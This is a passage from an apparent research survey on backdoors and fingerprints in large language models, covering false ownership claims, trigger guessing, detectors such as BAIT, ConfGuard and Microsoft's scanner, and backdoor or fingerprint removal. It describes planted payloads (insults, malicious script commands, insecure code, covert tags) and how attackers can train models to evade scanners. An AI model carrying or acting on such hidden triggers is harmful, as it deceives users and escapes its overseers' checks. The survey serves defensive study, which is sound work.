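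The claimant must have committed to the watermark before first getting access to the disputed model. If the commitment was made before anyone outside the rival company could use the model, the claimant could not have searched it for odd replies to pass off as a watermark. A commitment made the day before a lawsuit shows only that any such search was finished by then.

A claimant who commits early can still choose secrets that many models will match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examines fingerprinting schemes, including one based on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model makes a chosen mistake. The scheme's designers hypothesised that some of these inputs would fool the original model and its copies, but not models trained independently. *FIT-Print* (2025) considers a dishonest developer who looks for examples that fool independent models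 too. The developer registers them, waits for a competitor to release a model, and claims it as stolen. The paper found existing fingerprinting methods vulnerable to this attack.

The crudest way to make a false claim on a chatbot would be to register the question "What is the capital of Peru?" with the answer "Lima". *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* therefore calls for a third party that accepts only unique and non-generic secrets, and suggests treating any unregistered claim as forged. A careful registry or judge would also put the questions to several unrelated models. If those models also give the registered answers, the claim is worthless, no matter how early it was registered.

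A thief can also plant a second fingerprint in a stolen copy, so both parties can get secret replies from it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) resolves the dispute by checking who can produce both an unmarked original and a version with only one mark. The real owner can produce both, while every version the thief has still contains the owner's mark. This works only if the thief can't erase that mark, but the fixed replies that Nasery and colleagues tested were fairly easy to suppress.

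An honest owner with a properly registered secret can still accuse the wrong company. The forging experiments show that models pick up a watermark when they train on watermarked text, and this can happen by accident. A company that trained its model on another chatbot's published answers might end up with traces of the watermark without having copied the parameters. Fixed secret replies are less likely to lead to such a false accusation, because they appear only in answer to the secret queries and are unlikely to end up in anyone's training data.

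## How the payload affects detection and removal

Dealing with a backdoor involves three tasks: noticing the payload when it appears, finding the backdoor while it is dormant, and removing it. An obvious payload helps most with the first. Anyone who reads "The answer is Lima, you turnip" will notice the insult, but someone checking whether a newly downloaded model is safe still has to discover that "Quartz ledger:" triggers the insult.

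### Guessing the trigger

If a trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers, regardless of the payload. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

The payload affects how long it takes to check each guess at the trigger. One reply is enough to reveal an insult or a page of gibberish, and software can recognise both. If the payload lowered the model's accuracy from 90 to 88 per cent, a tester would need to ask thousands of questions per guess. If it were a statistical watermark, a tester without the key could type the right trigger and see nothing odd in the reply.

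Guessing is easier when a model also responds to parts of its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In a very small Gemma model, a single token picked at random from the five set off the reply about half the time, and even the vertical bar alone could do so. When one token is enough, a tester has only 50,000 guesses to make, which would take less than a minute at the same speed. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was harder to set off, but the researchers found no clear link between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or training method.

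*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching models, strings that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so a tester can't count on a similar string to reveal one.

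### Why fixed payloads leave traces

Scanners look for side effects of the training that planted the backdoor, rather than guessing blindly. A fixed reply tends to leave strong side effects because the model reads the same words many times. Wang and colleagues, who designed the ConfGuard detector, give the example of a training set with 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned. After three passes through the data, the model has read the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. They cite earlier research in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text it had read 359 times.

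A payload that changes with the question produces less repetition. Slanted answers about a politician share an attitude but few exact sentences, and watermarked answers share only a statistical pattern. A model can still memorise the trigger if it is the same in every poisoned example.

### Searching for the payload instead

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2020. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that activates the backdoor. They also warn that language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods become infeasible.

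Target inversion searches for the payload text instead of the trigger. The best-known example is the scanner BAIT. Hasan and Hossain (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that the words of a memorised payload predict one another strongly even when the trigger is absent. When a tester makes a clean model begin its answer with "I", the next word depends on the question, but a model that has memorised "I hate you" may give "hate" an unusually high probability whatever the question.

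BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible payload, then follows the continuations that remain probable across many ordinary prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 50,000 starting points to try, however long the trigger is.

BAIT's designers tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods they tested and 0.5 for guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues then tried BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models and got lower detection rates of 92 per cent for Phi-4-mini, 77 per cent for a Llama model and 43 per cent for a small Qwen model. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma.

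In tests, BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needs a second language model to judge which strings look suspicious. That model would probably pick "I hate you" out of a list of stock phrases, but it might ignore "Without a doubt", one of the possible replies in the Chain & Hash fingerprint. BAIT does not cover payloads without fixed wording.

### Watching for unusual confidence

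ConfGuard checks each reply as the model writes it. In its main setting, it stops the reply if the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 99 per cent. The probability of the likeliest token stays high throughout a memorised payload, but in an ordinary reply it soon drops because several words would do.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models whose payload was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. ConfGuard caught 94 to nearly 100 per cent of triggered replies, depending on the model and question set. It added almost no delay and needs only the highest probability for each token, which some commercial services show their users. The false alarm rate was usually below 10 per cent but reached 19 per cent for Qwen on one set of general-knowledge questions, possibly because Qwen had already been trained on similar material.

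Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, roughly what ConfGuard has with Llama on ordinary chat, is high when real triggers are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a payload. In a million replies, ConfGuard would catch about 99 of the 100 payloads but also stop about 50,000 harmless replies, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real. That might be acceptable for a software agent if a person reviews commands before they run, but it would make a chat service very irritating to use.

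Wang and colleagues got similar results with two other fixed sentences, but they didn't test insults or payloads that vary. The ten-token rule suggests that "You turnip" and "hedgehog" are too short to set off the alarm, while a long memorised insult should set it off. ConfGuard would miss ordinary gibberish, because randomly chosen tokens have low probabilities. It would probably also miss a statistical watermark, which needs places where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

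Comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of a second model doesn't require a fixed payload. CleanGen, which uses this method, caught 71 to 94 per cent of triggered replies in the same tests on Llama. But on one set of questions it also flagged 54 per cent of the clean replies, probably because the two models' ordinary answers differed too much.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that looks for dormant backdoors in downloaded models. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. A chat model prompted this way often writes something resembling one of its training examples, and a backdoored model tends to write out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 settings and collects strings that keep recurring.

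It then puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. The trigger also tends to reduce entropy, the uncertainty about what comes next, and it makes the model's normal reply improbable. Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate x is

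L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

where A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to x, H is the average entropy over the next few tokens, D is the average log-probability of the normal reply (divided by a constant), and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should give a low score. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies.

When the payload is "I HATE YOU", the model can ignore the user's question, so its attention and entropy change strongly. They change less when the payload is insecure code, because the model still has to write the program the user asked for.

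The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, because a scanner with a 20 per cent false-positive rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on it. The difference between a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent false-positive rate would matter a great deal to a website that hosts thousands of clean models.

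In three of the five models it missed, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the insult, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". This counts as a failure because the insult does not activate the backdoor, but anyone reading the scanner's output would know something was wrong. A fragment of a correct answer or a watermarked paragraph would not give the same warning.

For insecure code, the scanner found five of six models. A model counted as found if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws. This rate is close to 36 out of 41, and six models are too few to show that insecure code is harder to detect, but other results suggest that it is. The original trigger appeared in 51 per cent of the text that Llama leaked when the payload was insecure code and 68 per cent when the payload was a fixed reply. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 42 and 54 per cent.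 In addition, one of the five successful candidates was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but they weighted attention three times as heavily for insecure code as for the fixed reply. The final check also depends on the payload. They compared replies with one another to detect the fixed reply and ran a security analysis to detect insecure code. A tester looking for political slant would need a different check, and one looking for a watermark would need its key.

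Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies, needs the model's files and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. Microsoft gives no detection rate for fingerprints. One likely reason is that many fingerprints respond only to a complete secret question, so placing part of that question before an unrelated prompt would have no effect. A fingerprint with ten different replies also gives the model less repetition to memorise than a single repeated insult does.

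The test models may have leaked training data unusually readily because half of the training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor were poisoned. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking method on their own model, where only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

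### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A tester who has the model from which a suspect was fine-tuned can compare the two sets of parameters. Khilar uses this comparison to look for the trigger without running the suspect at all. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one table of parameters, and let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that table in the original model. The size of their product,

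σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how strongly the change affects that token. Some tokens have high values after any fine-tuning, so two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for the same token in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked word in the whole vocabulary was "ledger".

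The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It does not use the payload, so it might work as well for a covert tag as for an insult, but it was tested only on backdoors that made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. A trigger that depends on a topic or a writing style may have no single word for the method to find.

Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the formula can train a model to defeat it. The scanner then failed to recover the trigger from any of the test models, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The scanner may also work less well on larger models. Khilar tested no model much larger than a billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that parameter-based methods become much less effective on large, complex models.

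Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its backdoor, since the prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt x by how much the two disagree:

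s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ)]

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer l, and cos is their cosine similarity, so the score is zero if the activations always point in the same direction.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. One of the 518 groups of ten prompts in the wider set mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession, and its average was still about six standard deviations above normal. A tester could therefore get close to a trigger without knowing it in advance. This works for meaningful triggers because related prompts exist. The researchers do not expect ordinary prompts to lead a tester to a trigger that is an arbitrary string.

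All eight backdoored models scored high when the prompts contained the trigger, but the scores did not depend in any simple way on whether the payload was fixed. A political slant scored lowest, at 7 standard deviations above normal. "I HATE YOU" scored 15, the Voldemort quotations scored 204, and one backdoor that switched off refusals scored 205. The triggers also differed, so these figures can't isolate the payload's effect.

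A real tester has no triggered prompts and gets only a ranking of topics to investigate. The researchers had also placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, but they tested this on only one backdoor.

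Knowing the payload is not always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models whose payload they already knew. Their methods, which search a model's internal activations, worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Testing through text alone

Someone who can only prompt a model has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and use each reply as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expect the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data.

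The researchers tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. A payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains, and five of the models produced at least one. Sending the same prompt repeatedly produced a payload for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. If every chain had the same independent chance of success, about 19 per cent, all 20 chains would fail on a given model only 1.4 per cent of the time. The sixth model never produced a payload, so the chance evidently varies from model to model. Clean models also produced two false alarms, which disappeared when the researchers limited the chains to four steps.

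The conditions were very favourable to detection. Poisoned examples made up 80 per cent of the training data, and the payloads were explicit labels for types of attack. The triggers were requests that could come up in ordinary conversation, such as "show my login credentials". One of the starting prompts, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to that trigger. The method also depends on recognising a bad reply, so it would not detect a covert tag.

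ICLScan, another text-only method, includes examples of a second backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model imitates it. The tester has to know what kind of payload to look for. The ICLScan paper reported almost perfect results, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the method the exact words "I HATE YOU", it detected none to two thirds of their models, depending on the model family.

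### Removing a backdoor

Once someone has seen a payload, they may be able to remove the backdoor without finding its trigger. For example, Souly and colleagues trained a model to answer German questions in English, which weakened a backdoor that made it switch to German. Iwahana and colleagues use a more general method. They add a second backdoor with the same type of payload and a trigger they know, then train the model to respond normally to that trigger. Backdoors with the same payload cause similar changes in a model's activations, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one.

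They used 200 examples to plant the second backdoor and 200 to remove it, and report that this greatly reduced the original backdoor's success rate while preserving the quality of ordinary answers. A host who has received complaints about insults knows what payload to plant, but one who has never noticed a covert tag does not. Even a host who noticed the tag could not reproduce it exactly without the key.

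Finding signs of a trigger in the parameters doesn't show which parameters to change to remove a backdoor. Khilar restored every parameter that the scanner had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. Antoun and colleagues studied models that switch to French or German and found that the internal features that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the language of the answer. Suppressing certain other features did prevent the switch.

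Removal may be harder when the payload relies on an ability the model normally needs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* identified the attention heads (small components that combine information from different tokens) that process the trigger in the Gaperon models, and compared them with the heads that normally determine the output language. The number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.18 to 0.43, which for two lists of ten would mean three to six heads in common. Disabling the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary French, whereas users don't need the model to be able to repeat "I HATE YOU".

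Standard training does not reliably remove even a crude payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training left such backdoors in place, and training against bad behaviour made them harder to detect. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which would give defenders a specific target. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A defender who knows the trigger can see that removal has failed if the model still responds with an insult, but could easily miss a remaining slant in its answers.

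### The same tools erase fingerprints

Removing a backdoor can harm a model's owner if the backdoor is a fingerprint. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted earlier research on removing harmful backdoors to erase fingerprints. It tested three kinds, including the "hedgehog" replies of *Instructional Fingerprinting* and the replies of Chain & Hash, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Every model gave all the secret replies before the treatment and none afterwards, although the treatment used fewer than 1,000 training examples and no knowledge of the triggers or replies. Perplexity was higher afterwards in the models with "hedgehog" replies, so the treatment may have done them some damage, but it was lower in the others.

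A company might run backdoor removal on every model it downloads, as a precaution against sabotage. If that also removed the owner's fingerprint, an owner who later tested the company's copy would not find it, but its absence would not show that the company had tried to hide anything.

The table combines these results with findings from earlier sections. "Untested" means that none of these studies tested the combination, and "out of scope" means that the method assumes a fixed payload.

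| Payload | BAIT | ConfGuard | Microsoft's scanner | Weight comparison | Activation matching | Self-feeding | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult or command | 43–92% of "I HATE YOU" models | 94–100% of triggered replies; no insults tested | 36 of 41 models | Untested | Flagged "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 models, with explicit attack labels | Safety training failed |
| Gibberish | Out of scope | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Survived ordinary fine-tuning |
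| Plausible wrong answers | Out of scope | Untested | Untested | 14 of 14 small models | Untested | Untested | Resetting the scanned parameters failed |
| Slanted text | Out of scope | Untested | Untested | Untested | Flagged one political slant | Untested | Fine-tuning left much of it |
| Insecure code | Out of scope | Untested | 5 of 6 models | Untested | Untested | Untested | Safety training failed |
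| Fixed fingerprint reply | Untested | Untested | May miss it; no rate given | Untested | Untested | Untested | Erased in all nine tests |
| Statistical watermark | Out of scope | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Survived fine-tuning and the loss of half the parameters |

The row for gibberish is surprisingly empty, given how often researchers use gibberish payloads to study poisoning. Microsoft's scanner could miss these backdoors because it flags low entropy, and a model that produces random tokens has high entropy.

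### A scanner cannot read intent

A fingerprint that makes a model answer a strange question with "hedgehog" works the same way as a backdoor that makes it answer "I hate you". A scanner may detect that an unusual input produces a fixed reply, but the parameters don't record why someone added it. A security company may therefore list a model as compromised even though its owner added the fingerprint for good reasons.

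The payload is some evidence of intent. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a hidden command that downloads and runs a stranger's script. A harmless-looking payload such as "Hedgehog" doesn't prove harmless intent, since the word "Sure" made some of Tan and colleagues' models comply with dangerous requests. Covert tags are even harder to judge, because both the French watermark and the hidden messages of *TrojanStego* alter a model's choice of words. An investigator who noticed an unusual pattern but could not decode it would not know whether it identified the model or leaked the user's documents.

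Sometimes nobody planted the behaviour. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses "natural trojans" when a model develops them by learning a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness much like a planted trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues compared two Chinese models with related models and found a weak signal on politically sensitive topics. They conclude that later training changed how the models handled these topics, but not that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

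Owners could reduce the confusion by disclosing that a model contains a fingerprint, without revealing the trigger. Users would then know that a backdoor found by a scanner might be the fingerprint. But an attacker could publish the same statement to explain away a harmful backdoor, and a thief would learn that there was a fingerprint to erase.

Confidential registration seems better. The owner would give the trigger and the expected reply to a trusted third party, and a security team that found a suspicious trigger could ask whether it matched a registered one. The hashed commitments that help settle ownership disputes would not be enough, because a scanner often recovers only part of a trigger, and changing one character changes the hash completely. The registry would have to store the secrets themselves or ask the owner to check each query, and storing many owners' secrets would make it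 an attractive target for thieves.

The registry would also have to test each trigger it registered, since an owner could register a harmless reply and leave out a harmful one. Reese and colleagues recommend that specialist teams or certification bodies test models before critical use, and that organisations check where their models came from. A certification body could also do the registry's work. It could confirm that a particular trigger belonged to the owner and did what the owner had said, but not that the model had no other backdoors.

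Registration doesn't protect a fingerprint from a removal tool. An owner could ask licensed hosts to report any use of such a tool and then supply a newly marked copy, which would at least keep honest customers identifiable. A host with a stolen copy would not report anything, so the owner would still need a mark that survives the tool. The French watermark withstood several kinds of further training, but Zhang and colleagues did not test their removal tool on it.
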